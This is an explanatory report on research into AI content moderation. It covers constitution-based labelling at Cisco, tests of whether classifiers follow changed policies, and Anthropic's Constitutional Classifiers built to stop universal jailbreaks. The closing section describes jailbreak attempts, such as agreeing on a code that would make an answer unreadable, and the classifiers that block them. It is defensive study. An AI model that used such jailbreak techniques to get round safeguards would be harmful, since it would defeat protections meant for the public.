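Cisco looks for gaps in a constitution by giving it to models from different companies and finding conversations they label differently. An AI tool traces each disagreement to a passage and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. The models then label the same conversations again to check that the change worked. Revising the rule clarifies it for later conversations too, whereas a majority vote would settle the label for one conversation and leave the rule as vague as before.

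Berlin and Swanda tested constitutions for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. They used 392 conversations from HarmBench and a sample from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three sizes of GPT-5.4 and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

### People and models reading the same document

On HarmBench, the researchers compared three human labellers with three models that read the same constitutions. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous about intent on 30.1% of conversations, and the models on 8.4%. The gap was much smaller for the other categories. For harassment, the people split on 17 of the 392 conversations (4.3%) and the models on about 15 (3.8%). For hate speech, the people split on 9 (2.3%) and the models on about 5 (1.3%).

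Piracy requests may account for most of the gap in non-violent crime. The constitution explicitly covers piracy, but when a user asked how to download a copyrighted film for free, only one of Cisco's four labellers flagged the request. The paper reports 100 similar cases, and the three people in the comparison disagreed on 118 conversations in total. If the same labeller flagged all the piracy requests and was one of those three, most of the human disagreement came from one misunderstanding that a short training session might have cleared up. Without that labeller, the other three would have agreed with one another about piracy but been wrong every time.

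Berlin and Swanda argue more broadly that people can't hold such long documents in working memory, so they fall back on intuition. Labellers also tended to file a conversation under one category when several applied. The researchers concede that better training would probably prevent some of these errors, but retraining staff after every revision would cost too much, whereas a model reads the current version each time.

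### How much of the 57-fold fall is better agreement?

For WildChat, the researchers compared each constitution with a one-paragraph definition of the same category. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each model gave a different intent label from Opus 4.6, first with the paragraph and then with the constitution.

| | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
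| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 → 2.8 | 11.5 → 1.8 | 1.9 → 0.9 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 57-fold, is GPT-5.4 Mini's result for harassment. The median reduction across all 30 comparisons, including those for content, is about 5.5-fold.

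Some of the fall would happen automatically if the constitutions made models flag less. Two raters who each flag a share p of items, independently of one another, disagree on this share of all items:

Disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

If two raters each flag 3% of items at random, they disagree on about 58 items per 1,000. If they each flag 0.1%, they disagree on about 2. Disagreement falls 29-fold even though neither rater understands the rules any better.

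Cisco's constitutions probably reduced flagging. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI. The harassment constitution's high level of caution about flagging would have the same effect.

The 57-fold reduction also depends heavily on how the researchers sampled the conversations. For each category, they took 200 that Cisco's systems had marked as suspect and 1,000 that looked safe. Suspected harassment makes up 0.88% of the traffic, so they weighted the results to match. One disagreement over a safe-looking conversation therefore adds about 1 per 1,000 to the rate, and one over a suspect conversation adds about 0.04. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate of 0.4 implies that it agreed with Opus on all 1,000 safe-looking conversations and disagreed on about 9 of the 200 suspect ones. One more disagreement over a safe-looking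 conversation would have cut the reduction by more than two-thirds.

These weights allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in disagreement comes from fewer flags. The paper mentions as few as 16 harassment positives under the constitution. If these were all among the suspect WildChat conversations, they would represent about 0.07% of traffic, and two models flagging independently at that rate would disagree on about 1.4 conversations per 1,000. With the paragraph definition, Mini and Opus disagreed on 22.9 per 1,000, so they must have flagged at least 1.1% of traffic on average. Two models flagging independently at that rate would disagree on about 23 per 1,000. On these assumptions, fewer flags could explain at least a 16-fold fall, and better agreement would account for a further factor of three or four at most.

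Fewer flags are an improvement if the dropped flags were wrong, and the constitutions seem to have stopped models from flagging conversations that Cisco's systems had classified as safe. On the suspect conversations, the models agreed less than it appears from the table. GPT-5.4's rate of 1.0, with its narrow confidence interval, probably means it disagreed with Opus on about 23 of the 200.

Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the 191 disagreements that remained between Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. In most, each model cited a different provision of the same document, much as models did on ModerationBench. A person could choose between the provisions only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model, over-flagged in 93% of its disagreements with Opus, often because it reacted to a harmful keyword and missed the exclusion that applied.

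A model may give different answers when it judges the same item more than once. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), models applied written principles to pairs of chatbot answers. Under the same principles, different models agreed on 73% of their votes, and repeated votes by the same model agreed only 81% of the time. Cisco's experiment didn't measure this inconsistency because each model labelled each conversation once.

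### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Cisco has less evidence on accuracy than on agreement. On HarmBench, successive revisions of the harassment constitution raised F1 against the human labels from 0.47 to 0.65. The first version missed 26 of the 40 conversations that people labelled as harassment, and the later one missed about 19, nearly half. The false-positive rate fell from 1.7% to 1.2%. The gain therefore comes from about seven more correct flags and two fewer wrong ones.

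The reference labels came from the same people whose consistency the paper criticises. The first version excluded political criticism of public figures, and 17 of its 26 misses were requests for defamatory content about named politicians. Some of the improvement may come from changing the category's definition to fit the labellers' view more closely.

Outsiders can't check these judgements because Cisco hasn't released the constitutions, which contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and examples of attacks. Both researchers work for Cisco's AI security business, which uses the documents in its products, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They also didn't test which parts of a constitution matter, so most of the effect might come from the worked examples or from the exclusions.

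A Princeton study, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), also tested rewriting rules until readers agree. The researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and had five models judge whether chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

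The researchers then took the five principles that divided readers most in a separate test. One model read each principle in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, some narrow and some broad, while another rewrote the text to reduce disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all readings lead to the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly. Entropy started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.1 for all five principles.

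The new rules were often easier to satisfy. A requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a ban on promoting or condoning them (the paper's discussion reverses the two versions, but its list of original rules supports this order). An answer about cooking easily satisfies the new rule, but a strict reader might say it fails the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But labellers will agree when almost every answer satisfies a rule, whether or not the rule captures what its author wanted, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that it does.

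### Models can agree because they make the same mistakes

Cisco used models from three companies because models from the same family may share biases. Research outside moderation suggests that mixing families gives only limited protection. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

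Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both erred on a set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, so shared errors may persist as models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for automated graders, which agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

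Shared errors are a particular problem for Cisco's revision process because when every model makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a review. People can sometimes find what models miss. On HarmBench, one of the four labellers flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. The disagreement revealed that the hate-speech constitution had no rule on genocide denial.

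### Equally accurate classifiers can reach different verdicts

Classifiers that learn only from labels can disagree with one another for arbitrary reasons. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a public reference model.

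On average, two of these versions disagreed on 8.3% of test items, and at least one version disagreed with another on 34.2%. The larger figure tends to rise with the number of versions, so 8.3% is a better guide to how many verdicts would change if a platform replaced one version with another. The versions even disagreed on some texts that human labellers had all agreed on.

Gomez and colleagues compare a classifier whose decisions depend on a random seed to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that it violates freedom of expression and fair procedure even when its decision is right. An author whose post is removed because of the seed can't learn why or contest the reasoning. The problem is probably smaller in current systems than in these experiments, because the classifiers tested were small by today's standards and the researchers chose datasets designed to be difficult. On three of the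 four main datasets, the reference model was right less than 70% of the time.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven commercial systems on hate speech about 125 groups and found systematic differences in what they classed as hateful. Some test sentences combined a slur with praise, as in "All [slur] are great people." According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. Because each system's behaviour follows a recognisable principle, a written rule could settle that difference.

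Research on models that predict reoffending suggests that arbitrariness may also be milder than the worst case implies. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap. Many such models can still agree about most people.

### What disagreement between people can reveal

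Cisco treats disagreement as a sign that a rule is incomplete. Many researchers object that people can disagree about hate speech or toxicity because they hold different but reasonable views. On this basis, Röttger and colleagues distinguish prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies one written view, from descriptive labelling, in which people give their own views and the labels work like a detailed opinion survey.

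The argument for descriptive labels is that a single verdict hides how much people disagree about a post. A post that everyone finds hateful and one that divides people evenly can get the same label. The disagreement may also depend on social group. Earlier research that Röttger and colleagues cite found that LGBTQ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. If a platform keeps the individual labels, it can estimate how acceptable a decision would be to different users. A prescriptive guide requires someone to choose which view to encode, and that person may never have heard from the minority affected.

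The main reply is that a platform must either leave a post up or act on it, and users can reasonably expect the same treatment for the same post. Once a platform has adopted a policy, a disagreement between moderators means someone misapplied it or the text is unclear, and the platform can fix either. Descriptive labels also have practical problems. Labellers may disagree because of carelessness rather than a difference in belief, and a representative survey would need dozens or hundreds of people for each post.

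Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen view visible, so people can challenge it. This requires the guidelines to be published. Cisco's constitutions and the detailed rules that Bluesky's moderators follow are private, so people are held to a uniform standard that they can't read.

Descriptive labels help a platform decide what its policy should be, while prescriptive ones help it apply the policy it has chosen. Many existing datasets were labelled by people with vague instructions, so their labels neither survey opinion properly nor enforce a consistent rule. Röttger and colleagues therefore advise dataset creators to pick one approach.

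Splitting a rule into factual questions can produce verdicts that labellers disagree with. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same item differently when asked about the facts than when asked whether it breaks a rule based on those facts. Training a model on the factual answers introduced a notable error when the model was used to judge violations. Cisco's harassment constitution uses partly factual questions, such as whether the target is a real person, and derives the verdict from the answers. Labellers could agree on every answer and still reject the verdict if asked directly whether the conversation was harassment.

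## Tests that change the rules and keep the content the same

Many platforms ban similar content, such as threats and slurs, so a model can often guess the right answer from what it learned in training, without reading the policy. Guessing stops working when the rules change so that the same content needs the opposite verdict.

### One post under two policies

Suppose someone posts "People over 70 are parasites and shouldn't be allowed to vote." Policy A bans dehumanising attacks on people because of their race, religion, sex, disability or age. Policy B is the same but leaves out age. The post breaks policy A and complies with policy B, so a classifier has to use the list of groups to get both verdicts right.

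A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it is right once per pair. Its accuracy is 50%, but it never gets both verdicts right. The table shows how five imaginary classifiers would score on many such pairs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Pairs right | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50% | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
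| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 25% | 50% |
| Applies every policy backwards | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the policy | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

F1 is a poor measure here because a classifier that flags everything scores 0.67. The share of verdicts that change is no better, since the backwards classifier also scores 100%. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* uses this share but also checks accuracy against labels for the new policy.

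That study tested 13 models, three of them built for safety evaluation, on requests to chatbots. When the prompt redefined what counted as unsafe, the models mostly still applied the definition they had learned in training. New facts affected their judgments more than new definitions did. Explaining recent slang and events raised their average F1 by 0.06 on 194 requests that were hard to judge without that knowledge.

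### Images that break one policy and comply with another

*PolicyShiftGuard*, published in July 2026, introduced PolicyShiftBench, an image benchmark with 2,000 test items built from 265 images. All but three of the images are allowed in some items and forbidden in others. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them. A policy for medical education might allow nudity in a medical setting, while one for a family service might ban it everywhere.

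Three AI models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and the researchers took the majority answer. A program then applied each policy to those answers to produce the label that counts as correct. An image's label therefore changes only when the policy does, but a mistake about the image can make its label wrong under several policies. People who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with 88% to 90% of them, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

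To calculate the paired score, the researchers group the prompts that share an image and a kind of risk. Within each group, they form every possible pair whose correct verdicts differ:

Paired score = average over groups of (pairs with both verdicts right / all such pairs)

The table shows results for some of the models, averaged over policies from the families used to train PolicyShiftGuard and policies held back from its training.

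| | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard models** | | | |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 19.6% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2% | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6% | 57.9% | 10.5% |
| **General-purpose models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6% | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 49.4% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 39.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 57.8% | 45.5% |
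| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| **Trained on changing policies** | | | |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 76.9% | 72.1% |

None of the six existing guard models tested got more than 10.5% of the pairs right, while random guessing would get about 25%. They did worse than chance because they usually gave the same verdict under both policies. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but this seems to be because it flagged most images.

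Larger general-purpose models did better, though even Gemini got only about half of the pairs right. Stronger models released since then may adapt better.

PolicyShiftGuard's lead is less clear on the held-back policies. Gemini had higher accuracy on them (78.3% against 69.9%) and a higher F1, while PolicyShiftGuard had a higher paired score (70.4% against 55.9%). The measures can rank models differently because accuracy includes every item and the paired score includes only items that have an opposite. PolicyShiftGuard's training also directly rewarded it for separating such pairs, which may explain why it does best on the paired score.

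### Five policies for the same images

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) shows how a guard model can score perfectly without following the policy. The researchers used an image editor to make a harmless version of each harmful image, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 such pairs under five policies. L1 allows everything. L2 allows sexually suggestive content but bans extreme violence and the promotion of self-harm, while L3 and L4 are closer to ordinary social norms. L5 bans even pictures of a kiss and classes 59% of the images as unsafe.

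The table gives accuracy for L1, where F1 is undefined because nothing is unsafe, and F1 for the rest.

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16% | 14% | 33% | 66% | 52% |
| GLM-4V-9B (general-purpose) | 0% | 15% | 28% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general-purpose) | 47% | 21% | 37% | 71% | 70% |

Llama Guard scored 100% under L1, which allows everything, because it flagged nothing. It scored 0% under three of the other policies because it didn't find a single violation. GLM-4V apparently flagged nearly everything. Its results are almost the same as those of a classifier that flags everything, which would score 0% under L1 and 74% under L5.

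F1 tends to fall when violations are rarer, so the low scores under L2 and L3 don't prove that permissive policies are harder to follow.

Piao and colleagues also trained models on labels from a single policy. After ordinary fine-tuning on L1, a Qwen model labeled every image safe regardless of the policy. Fine-tuning on L5 raised its F1 under L5 from 70% to 84% but lowered its accuracy under L1 from 47% to 41%. QwenGuard-7B, a guard model built around one set of categories, scored 84.6% on the benchmark designed for those categories but 32.8% overall across the five policies, compared with 48.7% for the general-purpose Qwen model.

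The researchers propose reinforcement learning as a remedy because it rewards correct verdicts instead of making the model copy example answers. On QwenGuard's training data, this method avoided most of the damage, but the overall score of 45.6% was still below the starting model's. Adding edited image pairs to the training data raised the score to 49.4%, less than a point above the starting model's. The model trained without those pairs got only 4% of the pairs right on PolicyShiftBench.

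Llama Guard 4 had similar trouble applying Bluesky's policy to posts. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard models also often missed clear violations when checking AI agents' actions on websites.

### Deleting one rule from a list

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a simpler test on text. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy and checked whether the model now called the conversation safe. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B called it safe 64% of the time, or 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply policies supplied by users, called it safe only 36% of the time.

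Reordering the rules also affected DynaGuard, even though their meaning stayed the same. On another dataset, its accuracy fell from 81.7% with the original order to an average of 74.2% over three tests with other orders. Training a model on prompts that contain policies evidently doesn't guarantee that it will use the policies.

The conversations in the deletion test came from DynaBench, a benchmark whose rules include "Never use emojis". *SafePyramid* (2026) objects that checking such rules is closer to following instructions than to applying a safety policy. This probably makes the result worse for DynaGuard, because a model shouldn't already have a strong tendency to flag emojis. The test also only removes rules, so it doesn't show whether a model would start flagging content when someone adds one.

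### Training a model to read the policy

To make a model read the rules rather than guess, *CoPE* trains it on the same content many times under different policies, with conflicting labels. If a post counts as hate speech under one policy and as acceptable under another, the model can't succeed by learning what hate speech usually looks like.

The researchers began with a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. They wrote four variants of each, from very permissive to very strict. In some areas, they then made three to five smaller changes to each version, such as removing one protected group, and kept the rest of the wording the same, as in the example about older people. This produced 15 to 25 policies in each of those areas.

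Contradictory labels for the same content teach a model to follow the policy only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the researchers had a language model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. An AI labelling tool then applied both versions to the same content. Where the labels differed, people decided which reading was more faithful and revised the policy. They repeated this until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9, then used the labels to fine-tune a model with 9 billion parameters.

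The table compares the resulting model's F1 score with those of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from 2024, and Llama Guard 3, a guard model. The researchers left out Llama Guard 3 where its categories didn't cover the area.

| | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 74% |
| Hate speech (public dataset) | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | |
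| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 60% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 73% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | |

CoPE's results are impressive for its size, but all of its advantage over GPT-4o comes from the team's own test sets. The test policies and content were new to the model, but the policies came from the same process as the training data. On the public Ethos dataset, all three models were within a point of one another. CoPE also did poorly with the definitions that Paschalides and colleagues gave it, which suggests that its training may not carry over to policies written in another style.

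*CoPE* reports average F1 across policies, but not how often the model got both sides of a contradictory pair right. Its results therefore show that the model classifies content well under varied policies, but not how reliably it changes its verdict when one group is removed from the list. *CoPE* notes that the field had no well-defined measure of steerability.

PolicyShiftGuard's training addresses such changes directly. It first learns from 3,000 examples in which the order and labels of the policies vary, so that it can't rely on where a rule appears. It then trains on pairs made up of the same image, one policy that blocks it and one that allows it. For each pair, the training adds a penalty:

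Penalty = max(0, m − (score under the blocking policy − score under the allowing policy))

The score measures how strongly the model favours the verdict "unsafe", and m is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero when the score under the blocking policy is at least m higher than the score under the other policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both and receives the full penalty every time.

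Removing this penalty lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 from 76.9% to 59.2%, below its score before it was trained on any pairs. The second stage as a whole had a mixed effect on the paired score, which rose from 57.5% to 70.4% on held-back policies but fell from 83.1% to 73.8% on familiar ones. The stage seems to have made the model more adaptable but somewhat worse at applying the policies it had already learned.

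Other developers also train on edited policies. *SingGuard* (2026) widens rules, adds exemptions or changes what counts as evidence of intent, then relabels the content under the new text. *AdaGuard* (2026) makes similar edits to policies for AI agents and adds relevant rules that the agent didn't break, so that the model doesn't learn to treat a longer policy as a sign of a violation.

### What OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-safeguard

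OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing about the supplied policy before it gives a verdict, and developers can read the reasoning. For its main test, OpenAI put several policies in one prompt and measured multi-policy accuracy:

Multi-policy accuracy = items with the right verdict under every policy / all items

This measure is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, so readers can't calculate accuracy per policy from its results.

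| | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

OpenAI started from the two gpt-oss models at the bottom, and training them to apply policies added 11 to 14 percentage points. The gain was smaller, about 3 to 4 points of F1, on two public datasets with one set of labels each. The training may help most when a model has to keep several policies apart, but small errors also add up faster in multi-policy accuracy, which could explain some of the difference.

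The policies in this test don't have to contradict one another, so it isn't a paired test. A model could do well by recognising several kinds of harm and matching each to a policy by its title. OpenAI hasn't published how often gpt-oss-safeguard gets both verdicts right when changing only one rule should reverse the verdict.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) warns that each additional policy in the prompt slightly lowers accuracy. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but the guide suggests 400 to 600, based on early testing. Cisco's harassment definition, which the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also had to apply, is probably far longer. The guide gives no figures for this advice, so operators should test short and long versions of their own policies.

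OpenAI says that for complex risks, training a classifier on labelled examples may be worth the effort because it can be more accurate than its reasoning model. In its guide, OpenAI expects such a classifier to do better with thousands of examples, though its technical report mentions tens of thousands. OpenAI recommends the reasoning model mainly when a harm is new or changing, when examples are scarce, or when a clear explanation matters more than speed. In some product launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

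### What written reasoning adds and costs

Studies disagree about whether reasoning in writing helps a model connect the content to the right rule. The table compares models that answered immediately with the same or closely related models that reasoned first.

| | Measure | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, not trained for the task | Paired score, PolicyShiftBench | 18.6% | 29.8% |
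| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, after its first training stage | Paired score, PolicyShiftBench | 70.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, not trained for the task | Accuracy, DynaBench | 63.1% | 65.0% |
| LPG-4B | Accuracy, DynaBench | 68.1% | 73.1% |
| ADAGUARD, 4 billion parameters | F1, new policies | 86.6% | 88.2% |

Reasoning helped the models that had no special training, but it made them much slower. Qwen3.5-35B took 13 seconds per image instead of 0.12, and Qwen3-4B took 7 seconds per conversation instead of 0.2. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by only two points, which alone would not justify the extra time, but its F1 rose from 27% to 55% because it had missed most of the violations without reasoning.

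Li and colleagues designed LPG to keep the benefit of reasoning without the delay of writing it out. They first train a model to reason in writing about what the user wants and then about which rules apply. They then train a second model to replace this text with ten internal steps, each of which passes on a list of numbers instead of words. This training brings the second model's internal state at the moment of the verdict closer to the first model's. The second model writes only the verdict and the number of any rule broken.

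With these ten steps, LPG reached 72.2% accuracy on DynaBench in 0.9 seconds. Removing the steps lowered accuracy by four points. Written reasoning was about a point more accurate but took nearly five times as long. LPG's lead over other guard models is less certain. On DynaBench, it beat DynaGuard-8B by 0.4 points, less than the paper's margin of error for repeated runs (up to 1.3 points). LPG had a much larger lead on a second dataset, GuardSet-X, but it had been trained on examples from it.

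Another approach is to reason only when it seems useful. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the bank Capital One, unrelated to the similarly named AdaGuard above. It can be set to answer at once, always reason, or decide separately for each policy whether to reason. During training, the researchers also generate a direct answer for each policy that the model chose to reason about. The model earns the highest reward when reasoning corrects a wrong answer and the heaviest penalty when reasoning makes a right answer wrong.

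Averaged over six tests, ADAGUARD's F1 was 89.3% when it answered directly, 89.7% when it always reasoned and 90.3% when it chose whether to reason. The average times were 2.6, 11.6 and 7.5 seconds, respectively. Nearly all of the benefit of reasoning came from hard cases, where it raised F1 by 7 to 9 points in versions at earlier stages of training.

By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts on which the model chose to reason, but it also made about 17% wrong that had been right. As with added rules, many decisions changed but the net gain was small.

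Kazemi Rad and colleagues defined the hard cases by how often AI models disagreed about the verdict, and AI models also produced the reference verdicts. The labels are therefore likely to be least reliable in these cases, where reasoning appears to help most. The test policies are also synthetic, so they may not resemble the ones companies write.

More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its average F1 fell from 90.5% to 90.0% and then 82.0%, while the time per item rose from 8 to 22 and then 63 seconds. A limit on output length might explain some of the drop, since OpenAI's guide advises leaving plenty of room for reasoning. Either way, operators can't assume that the highest setting is the most accurate.

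PolicyShiftGuard provides the strongest evidence against written reasoning. In the first training stage, a version that wrote out its reasoning and one that answered directly trained on matching sets of 3,000 examples. The direct version did much better on both familiar and held-back policies. The gap in F1 widened after the second stage, but that comparison is less fair because the reasoning version used reinforcement learning and the direct version trained on opposing pairs.

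Several differences could explain why reasoning helped LPG and hurt PolicyShiftGuard. LPG reads conversations in which users may disguise what they want, and it searches an average of 14 rules and sometimes as many as 91. PolicyShiftGuard looks at a single image and always has seven policies in a similar format. The hard part may be detecting a detail in the image, and writing more text doesn't make the model better at that. LPG also trained on reasoning examples written by a larger model that had been given the correct verdict and the rule broken, which ruled out many misleading explanations. No study has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

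*ConsisGuard* (2026) distinguishes two ways written reasoning can fail. A model may misapply the policy in its explanation, or it may explain the policy correctly but give a verdict that doesn't follow from that explanation. Moderators should therefore check even a convincing explanation against both the policy and the verdict.

### A model can follow a bad policy perfectly

None of these tests measures whether a policy is sensible, fair or lawful. In the example about older voters, a classifier that applies policy B perfectly leaves the abusive post up because the policy omits age. *CoPE* states that whether a policy is wise doesn't matter for its training. If a policy allows content that the law forbids, a model that follows the policy more closely will leave that illegal content up more consistently.

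The CoPE paper warns that governments could also use steerable models to remove political speech more cheaply, and cites a finding that at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning against disfavoured speech. It suggests licences that forbid mass surveillance, but acknowledges that these are hard to enforce.

For some content, a guard model may be safer if it doesn't follow the supplied policy. The most permissive policy in the benchmark by Piao and colleagues counts images of self-harm as safe, so a model that flags them scores lower. An operator may reasonably want a few prohibitions that no prompt can switch off, such as a ban on sexual images of children. A steerability score doesn't distinguish a model that enforces such a limit from one that fails to process the policy.

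Paired tests also need policies with clear answers. CoPE's training excludes rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, although platforms need such rules for misinformation and harassment. On Bluesky posts, even the researchers often disagreed about which of two models had applied the policy better. Cases like these can't go into a paired test until someone decides the right verdict.

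## Laboratory tests of classifiers trained on data generated from a constitution

Classifiers trained on examples generated from a constitution don't need the rules in their input each time they classify something. The best-documented ones are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025.

The results concern prompts to the chatbot Claude and its answers, not people's posts. They are also dated, because the tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the classifiers. In the 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% and say that the 2025 version's refusals and computing costs limited its use.

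The 2025 work aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, so a guardrail could prevent most of the harm even if it let a few answers through.

### From two lists to a training set

The constitution for chemical weapons consists of a forbidden list and a permitted list. The forbidden list covers stages such as acquiring, producing and weaponising highly toxic chemicals, and ways to evade the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer and includes ordinary chemistry, such as common medicines and the chemistry of baking, and everyday requests on other subjects, such as workout plans.

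It also includes harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as phishing scams, because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons and Claude's own training is supposed to deal with phishing. Other permitted entries reuse words from the forbidden list, as in purifying natural gas or developing a release system for a computer program. These entries presumably stop the classifier from treating words like "purify" and "release" as signs of a weapon.

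To turn the lists into training data, the researchers used a version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote prompts for the entries on both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to those prompts. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added a fixed pool of harmless prompts and answers that came from contractors, not from Claude's users.

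They trained two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and blocks forbidden requests, as well as attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer unreadable. The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it.

Both worked best when trained from a model with only general pretraining. Starting from the finished chatbot gave worse results with the same data, probably because its safety training had already led it to treat more kinds of content as harmful.

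### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Chatbots show their answers word by word, so a filter that waits for the end acts too late. The output classifier therefore estimates, after every token, how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the answer stops there. Training minimises this loss:

Loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over all positions t of BCE(y, pₜ)

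Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the estimate after token t. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −ln(pₜ) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce the largest loss. The next-token loss continues to train the model to predict text, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

The simplest choice for pₜ is the classifier's raw score at that position, sₜ. But a system that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. The researchers moved gradually from one to the other:

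pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

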